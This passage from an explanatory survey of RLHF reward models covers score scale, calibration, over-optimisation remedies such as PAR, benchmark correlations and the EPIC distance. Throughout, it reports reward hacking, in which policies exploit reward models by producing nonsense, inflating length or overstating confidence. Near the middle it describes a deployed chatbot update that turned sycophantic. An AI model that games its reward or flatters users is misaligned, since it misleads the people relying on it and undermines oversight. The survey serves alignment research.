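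Before any reinforcement learning, the smallest reward model already disagreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, on more than half of the pairs, whereas the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models agreed with it on 73% and 77%. A policy trained faithfully on the small model's preferences might therefore have lost to the references anyway, which makes the judge's verdict weaker evidence on its own. The example supports the verdict because readers can see without a judge that a summary without spaces is worse.

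The successful runs are harder to interpret because the policies trained with PPO wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and their win rate rose with length. Longer summaries may have been better, or GPT-3.5 may favour them. To control for length, Huang and colleagues grouped the summaries by the ratio of their length to the reference's. The PPO models still won more often than the supervised models at every ratio, so length doesn't account for the whole improvement.

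The earlier finding about reward whitening, which rescales each batch's rewards, relies on the same grouping: models trained with it won less often overall, but not when compared at equal length. Whether whitening did harm therefore depends on whether people wanted the longer summaries, and the judge's verdicts can't show that if the judge has a length bias. The grouping also isn't a controlled experiment, because the posts that get short summaries from one model may differ from those that get them from another.

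### Squashing the score around a reference

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether changing the scale during training prevents over-optimisation. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), draws $M$ responses to the same prompt from the reference policy, subtracts each one's score from the new response's score, applies the logistic function and averages:

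$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that people prefer the new response to one from the reference policy. It resembles quantile calibration, except that narrow wins count for less than wide ones. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the result, but rescaling them does.

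The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where training begins, and flattens as the policy's score rises above the reference score. With a single reference response, going from a tie to one point ahead raises the reward by 0.23, while going from four points ahead to five raises it by only 0.01. Fu and colleagues designed the reward this way because they consider high scores the least trustworthy.

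The main experiment used PPO to train Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 33,000 examples, with a reward model that ranked 70% of test pairs correctly. It compared PAR with seven other remedies. The table shows how the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies after one pass through the data. Win rates are against the supervised model and adjusted for response length. MT-Bench is a set of test conversations that the judge scores out of 10.

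| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Score from a reward model with a separate output for length | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
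| Score from a reward model trained with a squared penalty | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Logarithm of the logistic function, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Score from an average of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Standardising the scores did not help. It sets their mean and spread but leaves every ranking error in place, and the clipping range moves with the policy's own scores, so it can rise with them. The policy trained on the unmodified score ended up writing nonsense. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced a string of technical and cosmic vocabulary about "enchanting architectural mosaics". In another experiment, a policy asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with one in Las Vegas described the beaches at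 length.

Part of PAR's advantage may come from a stronger KL penalty. All the methods used a β of 0.005, but PAR rescales the reward, so the same β has a stronger effect. When a response scores close to the reference, one more raw point adds about a quarter of a point of reward, so the penalty acts like a β of 0.02 on the raw scores. Five points above the reference, another raw point adds so little that the penalty acts like a β of 0.75. Dividing the scores by their range also strengthens the penalty, more than dividing by their standard deviation does, which fits the difference between those two rows. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 on unmodified scores, the proxy score fell and the win rate improved. Capping the raw score at 5.0 had a similar effect.

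The paper's theorem doesn't explain the advantage either. It gives an upper bound of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ on the variance of the total discounted reward, where γ is the discount factor per token. These experiments use a γ of 0.999, so the bound is a million.

The most direct evidence that the position of the zero matters comes from a version that applies the same logistic function to the raw score, without subtracting a reference. PAR with a single reference response did much better than this version and about as well as PAR with ten. Both versions use the same reward model and the same curve, so the difference must come from where the curve is centred. If a reward model's scores for a prompt average 4, the uncentred curve is 14 times flatter there than at zero, so the policy learns little from real differences between responses. In plain training with a KL penalty, adding a constant to all of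 a prompt's scores would not change the ideal policy. It matters here because the logistic function shrinks equal gaps by different amounts depending on where they lie.

### Is there a score beyond which hacking begins?

Fu and colleagues describe high scores as the region where a policy is most likely to exploit the reward model. No general threshold on the raw score can mark this region, because the threshold would move with the arbitrary offset. In the paper's runs with A2C, an older relative of PPO, for example, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's win rate fell as its proxy score climbed from about 4.5 to 5.5. For the 9-billion-parameter version, increases in the score stopped bringing any improvement at only about 3.1.

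The paper also measures the threshold relative to reference responses. The preference probabilities implied by the scores matched the judge's win rates fairly well up to about 0.8, but above that the win rates were lower than the scores implied. This is consistent with absolute scores being uninformative, because a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points over the reference whatever the prompt's offset. The threshold still depends on the unit of the scores. If every score were doubled, the same responses would have an implied probability of 0.94. A developer could look for a similar threshold in a new reward model by comparing implied probabilities with judged win rates during a pilot run, but has no reason to expect it at 0.8.

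The best checkpoint from each method was about equally good. PAR mostly lengthens the period in which it is safe to stop training. When the team trained for a second pass through the data, the win rates of the two closest competitors declined while PAR's held steady. PAR's training reward also levels off while the win rate is still high, which gives a developer a reason to stop without consulting a judge. These results agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. A developer who can run frequent checks with a good judge may gain little from PAR.

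### Where the pattern holds and where it doesn't

The team repeated the comparison on Anthropic's helpfulness data with four base models and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the judge. In PPO runs on unmodified scores, two sizes of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found with GPT-3 models. Qwen3-4B did not, and its win rate improved gradually with or without PAR. Fu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's earlier training in reasoning explains the difference, but they didn't test this.

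Some of these failures involved more than over-optimisation. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma's proxy score climbed until about step 2,500 without a matching improvement, then collapsed, and the win rate fell to zero. A policy that was only exploiting the reward model would have kept its high scores. Fu and colleagues blame the critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards, which learns poorly when the rewards are large and variable. A final win rate near zero, like those in the table, doesn't show which fault caused it.

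GRPO has no critic, so it offers a partial test of this explanation. Unmodified scores caused less trouble with GRPO, but Llama 3.1's win rate still fell from about 68% to 52% while its proxy score rose, so group normalisation doesn't prevent over-optimisation. With PAR, the win rate fell only to about 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the unmodified score led to a slightly higher win rate than PAR, at 84% against 81%.

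Normalisation may also undo part of what PAR does. Suppose four responses score 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5 points above a single reference. The logistic function squeezes these differences into a range from 0.982 to 0.996, as intended, but GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the tiny standard deviation, which gives −1.53, −0.20, 0.62 and 1.11. The push towards the highest-scoring response is then nearly as strong as it would be with the raw scores.

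Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, often did as well or better. For Llama 3.1 it reached a win rate of about 74%, compared with 62% for GRPO with PAR. On ordinary preference data, training without a learned reward model is a serious alternative to correcting the model's scale.

### Centring scores inside the reward model

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, change the reward model instead of the training reward. They noticed that training with the Bradley–Terry loss makes the network's internal representations of responses vary more and more in length, which produces extreme scores. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of $B$ pairs:

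$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,\text{chosen}})+r(x_i,y_{i,\text{rejected}})\big]\right)^2 .$$

The penalty is the square of the batch's average score, multiplied by a weight λ. The centring penalty in the earlier study of mathematical web pages squared each score separately, so it also shrank the gaps between scores. With the batch penalty, scores of 50 and −50 cancel and add no penalty. Scores for different prompts can also be offset by different amounts, as long as the offsets average to zero, so the penalty fixes only the overall level.

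The reason this should make a reward model more robust is less obvious. Hong and colleagues' output layer has no added constant, so training can't satisfy the penalty by adjusting one number and has to change the weights or the representations. They report that the representations then vary less in length, including on prompts and response sources that weren't in the training data.

To test the effect on policies, the researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' design with ArmoRM as the gold model. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the regularised reward model followed the gold score better than one trained on the ordinary model. The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a high-quality preference dataset. The regularised version was more than 5% more accurate on RM-Bench's difficult tasks. The policy trained on it gave answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win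 rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. This combination is encouraging because such judges are usually biased towards longer answers.

Hong and colleagues trained the policies with RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Any constant shared by those responses cancels, so the better zero point can't have improved the policies. The reward models must have differed in how they ranked responses or in the size of the gaps between scores. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so smaller gaps would have strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward. Only a comparison with β retuned for each reward model could separate that effect from better ranking.

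### Confidence as a scoring error

Training on a reward model's scores can also make a policy overstate its confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) asked models to give a confidence level with each answer and found that reward models gave higher scores when the stated confidence was high, whether or not the answer was good. Policies trained on these scores with PPO claimed more confidence than their accuracy justified.

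The paper tests two corrections. One adds training pairs that teach the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and compares each score with a running average of earlier scores. Stating high confidence then raises the reward of a response that scores above the average and lowers the reward of one that scores below it. Both corrections reduced the calibration error of the Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B policies and kept their performance close to that of ordinary PPO.

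Correcting the reward model removes the bias at its source. Using a running average brings back the problem of where to set zero, because the average covers many prompts with different offsets. If the running average is 2 and every answer to a tax question scores above 3, the rule encourages confidence even in the wrong answers. First subtracting the scores of reference responses to the same prompt would avoid this, although a response that outscores its references can still be wrong.

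### How far to trust the judge

Most of these judges are models, and the proxy may share their biases. Gao and colleagues built their gold model and proxies on GPT-3, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not transfer. If the judge and the proxy both overrate long answers, both curves rise together and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Gao and colleagues' design also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can make incorrect answers more convincing, which could mislead human judges as well.

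Fu and colleagues checked one judge, GPT-5-nano, against people. Two of them compared 200 pairs of responses from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's PPO run with PAR. They preferred the policy's response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, and GPT-5-nano preferred it 68.5% of the time. Each of the two agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of individual pairs, and they agreed with each other on 78%. These results support relying on the judge's average for ordinary text. However, the sample contained no responses from the runs on unmodified scores, where a judge has to recognise exploitation of the reward model.

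The experiments are also small by current standards. The largest policy in any of them had 9 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues' test set had 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Gao and colleagues add that their policies couldn't manipulate the reward model on purpose, and that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

### A deployed system

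In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It noted that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

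In its account, OpenAI doesn't attribute the effect to the scale of any score. Such an effect could come from a new signal whose scale is too large, a deliberate choice of weights, or a new signal that pulls in the wrong direction at any weight. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart because the company changed several things at once and published no run with the user ratings removed.

The episode does show how an independent check can fail outside the laboratory. The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of its good results. None of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy.

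## Which checks predict how training turns out

To learn which checks are worth making, researchers measure many reward models before training, train a policy with each under the same settings, and correlate the measurements with the quality of the finished policies. Zang and colleagues did this with ten reward models in their audit. These studies are small because each data point requires a whole training run. A measurement can also correlate with policy quality only because it correlates with something else that matters, such as the reward model's accuracy.

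### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used this design to build a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They tested reward models on 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 chatbots, and on 2,555 prompts with checkable answers.

The researchers then used nine popular reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before this training, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for every reward model. The researchers then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine policies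 and three unmodified models, without knowing which was which.

The table shows the resulting Arena scores beside three measurements on the benchmark's hard prompts. Frick, Li and colleagues list these measurements in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary of the project. Accuracy is the share of votes that the reward model's scores match. The rank correlation compares the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots with the voters' ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability that one chatbot ranks above another and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

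| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Brier score | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1176 |
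| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1172 |

The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no visible improvement. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which implies that people would prefer it to the worst 56% of the time. Size did not predict the ranking, since the reward model with 340 billion parameters came last.

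Across these nine rows, accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena score, while the rank correlation and the Brier score have correlations of −0.05 and −0.06 with it. Frick and colleagues found the same pattern on the full set of votes, where accuracy was the best predictor and agreement with the voters' ranking of chatbots had almost no predictive value. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked the 20 chatbots almost perfectly, because errors on single responses average out over hundreds of prompts. But DPO trained on the model's choices between single responses, and the model got only 57% of those right on hard prompts.

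A reward model's accuracy near its worst category of prompt predicted the outcome of training better than its average accuracy over categories, with a correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome, but the team had picked reward models that did well on that benchmark, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation unreliable.

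The benchmark's headline correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine runs, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared 12 measurements over 12 domains, so some were bound to look good by chance.

The study can't test whether the scale of the scores matters, because DPO received only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Adding 50 points to every score, doubling every score or widening the gaps between scores would have produced the same 8,000 pairs and the same policy. The Brier score didn't predict the outcome, but that is therefore no evidence that calibration is unimportant in reinforcement learning, where the size of a gap affects how far the policy moves.

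### A benchmark against best-of-N and PPO

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did use reinforcement learning in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One domain, Ties, has requests with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It also tests whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right ones. Because this test compares two gaps, the offset and unit of the scores don't affect the result.

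The team scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and used each to pick the best of 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark average correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picked responses across seven standard tests. The Ties score had a weaker correlation, as one might expect, since picking the best response depends only on how the responses rank. The team chose a fairly weak generator because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

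They also ran PPO from the same supervised model with 17 of the reward models. The table groups these 17 models by how they were made. Before training, the policy scored 54.1 on the PPO measure.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, trained to be poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
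| Tulu base, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Over all 17 runs, the benchmark's correlation with PPO results is 0.72, but without the three deliberately poor reward models it is −0.72. Both figures are calculated from the scores that Malik and colleagues publish. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but it was no use for choosing among decent ones. In the first group, a benchmark gain of almost 20 points made no difference to the policy.

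In the bottom row, the reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 was also the best at picking responses, yet PPO with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. A reward model trained on the same data but starting from the Tulu base raised it by 6.3 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The mismatch they tested was mild, because both lineages descend from the same Llama base model and share a tokeniser. They did not run PPO with reward models from unrelated families.

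The team didn't establish why the mismatch hurts, but the scale of the scores is one possible reason. All the runs used a β of 0.05, and the team then repeated those with the top-scoring reward models at 0.0325, which is equivalent to multiplying the scores by about 1.5. The spread of scores can differ between reward models by far more than that, and did so by a factor of more than 80 among Christian and colleagues' ten models. If the Llama-based scores had a wider spread than the others, they would have needed a larger β, but the team tried only a smaller one. Another possible reason is that reward models tended to rank their own base model's responses higher than other reward models did, as the team found on 977 prompts. This preference may have pulled the Tulu policy towards a style it produced badly.

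The team reported the best checkpoint from each run, over several settings. This is a suitable way to measure how good a policy each reward model can produce, but it doesn't show how soon the policy would have started to deteriorate without monitoring.

### Spread on the policy's own responses

*RewardBench 2* does not explain why accurate reward models can train policies badly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers a mathematical reason, which is that a reward model may give nearly the same score to all the responses the policy writes.

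Suppose a policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response $y$, and raising that number makes the response more probable. The effect on the average score is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. If all the likely responses score close to the average, the factor in brackets is tiny for each of them. For an unlikely response the bracket may be large, but then $\pi(y\mid x)$ is tiny. The whole gradient is therefore small, and training barely moves.

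For example, suppose a policy writes a bad response and a middling one 49.95% of the time each and an excellent one 0.1% of the time, with true values of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0, 0.001 and 1, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, which wrongly ranks the middling response above the excellent one. Both sets of scores run from 0 to 1, but the variance under the policy is 0.001 for the accurate model and 0.25 for the inaccurate one. At the start of training, true value rises almost 1,000 times as fast with the inaccurate model. That model eventually leaves the policy stuck on the middling response, while the accurate model could in principle bring it to the excellent response after a very long time.

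The paper proves that this slowness persists, because when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, so the policy can't reach a steeper region soon. The time needed for a given gain is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Further theorems, for policies with one number per response, show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

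The experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. Five of the six reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. The sixth used the ground-truth scores, with the gaps between them shrunk on half the prompts.

| Reward used in training | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
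|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken version of the ground truth raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even the unmodified ground truth did worse than a learned reward model with higher variance. Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, largely because the researchers had deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with very low variance.

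More spread alone doesn't ensure a larger rise in true reward. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the most spread produced the largest rise in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. With longer training, true reward also levelled off sooner with the learned reward models than with the ground truth, and sometimes fell.

### Why rescaling doesn't create useful spread

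Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, but it can still leave only small gaps between most responses. In the example, multiplying the accurate scores by 16 gives them about the same variance as the inaccurate ones, but nearly all of that variance comes from the excellent response. If training samples four responses per prompt, 99.6% of the groups don't include that response, and the largest gap in those groups is 0.016 points. Multiplying by 16 also makes any errors in the scores 16 times larger and the KL penalty 16 times weaker relative to the reward.

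Group normalisation would completely repair the shrunken ground truth, because its gaps are small but correctly proportioned. However, the paper's main experiments used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Normalisation can't help when a reward model scores the likely responses almost equally because the model can't distinguish between them.

This makes spread worth measuring before training. A developer can draw about ten responses to each of several hundred prompts from the starting policy, score them and compute the standard deviation within each prompt. Pooling the scores first would mix in the prompts' offsets. Raw score gaps aren't comparable between reward models, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez note, so the developer needs something to compare the spread with. One option is how much the scores change when the batch size changes. Another is whether people agree with the model's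 ranking of the same responses, which separates real differences from noise. A prompt whose spread is no larger than the noise will contribute mostly error to training.

The check's result applies only to the policy as it was when tested. A reward model that separates a weak policy's responses well may give nearly equal scores to a better policy's responses, so the check is worth repeating during training.

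### Distance from a true reward

Accuracy ignores the sizes of gaps, and variance ignores whether they are right. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that compares the whole pattern of rewards without training a policy. They designed it for tasks with many steps, where an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$. EPIC first removes differences that can't change the best policy:

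$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and γ is the discount on future reward. For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, γ is zero, so the formula only subtracts the average score for that prompt. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for exact opposites.

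Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the distance. If three equally likely responses have true values of 0, 1 and 2, scores of 50, 52 and 54 have a distance of 0, and scores of 0, 1 and 8 have a distance of 0.20. The second set would pass any ranking test. But a distance of 0 doesn't guarantee the same result from RLHF, because doubling the scores halves the effective β.

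Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze where they knew the true reward. Two learned rewards, at EPIC distances of 0.03 and 0.06 from the true reward, produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, even after the researchers moved a wall. Two others, at 0.40 and 0.89, produced poor policies. The team also designed a misleading reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Mirage was only 0.00005 from the true reward when measured on an expert's path, but a policy trained on it failed. The problem showed up only when the researchers measured the distance on a mixture of expert and random movement, which gave 0.40.

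Gans's overrated response is a mirage of this kind. On the reference policy's responses, his faulty score is at distance 0.25 from true acceptability. This is barely further than the badly spaced but correctly ordered scores above, although only his score can make the policy worse than it was before training. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from training on the wrong reward, but their limit includes a factor for how much more often any situation comes up under the trained policies than in the test sample. This factor becomes very large when training moves a policy far from the reference.

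Later work found further weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's adjustment evaluates a learned reward on situations outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range between the best and worst policies.

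EPIC is hard to apply in RLHF because it measures the distance between two rewards, and nobody can supply the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in trained on much more human data. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, a reward model at distance 0.2 from the stand-in is at most 0.3 from the true reward. But establishing that the stand-in is within 0.1 is difficult for the same reason. A developer can also measure distances between several reward models and look for clusters, but models trained on similar data may agree because they share a bias.

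### Does calibration error predict the outcome?

None of these studies correlates a reward model's ECE with the result of reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues report a related measure, the Brier score, but for rankings of chatbots and with a training method that discards the gaps between scores. The shrunken ground truth is closer evidence, because it ranks every pair correctly but is badly calibrated on half its prompts. It slowed learning, but it is a single, extreme case.

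A study of this question would have to separate calibration from accuracy, since an overconfident reward model that makes more mistakes also has a higher ECE. The cleanest way is to make copies of one good reward model that keep the order of responses within each prompt but change the gaps between their scores. Dividing all the scores by a single temperature would be uninformative, because retuning β would undo it. The distortion should be uneven, for instance stretching gaps on code but not on chat, or stretching only the large gaps.

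Each copy would then need several random seeds and its own search for the best β, with the same search budget for every copy. Running the comparison with and without division by the group's standard deviation would test the claim that normalisation makes the scale irrelevant. People, or a judge unrelated to the reward model, would need to assess the policies at several points during training, because a bad scale might change how quickly a policy improves or how soon it deteriorates without changing its best checkpoint. The researchers should measure ECE on the policy's own responses as well as on the usual held-out pairs.

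Such a study could use small models, but it would need more runs than any of those above. Malik and colleagues had 17 reward models. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 29, and the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85.
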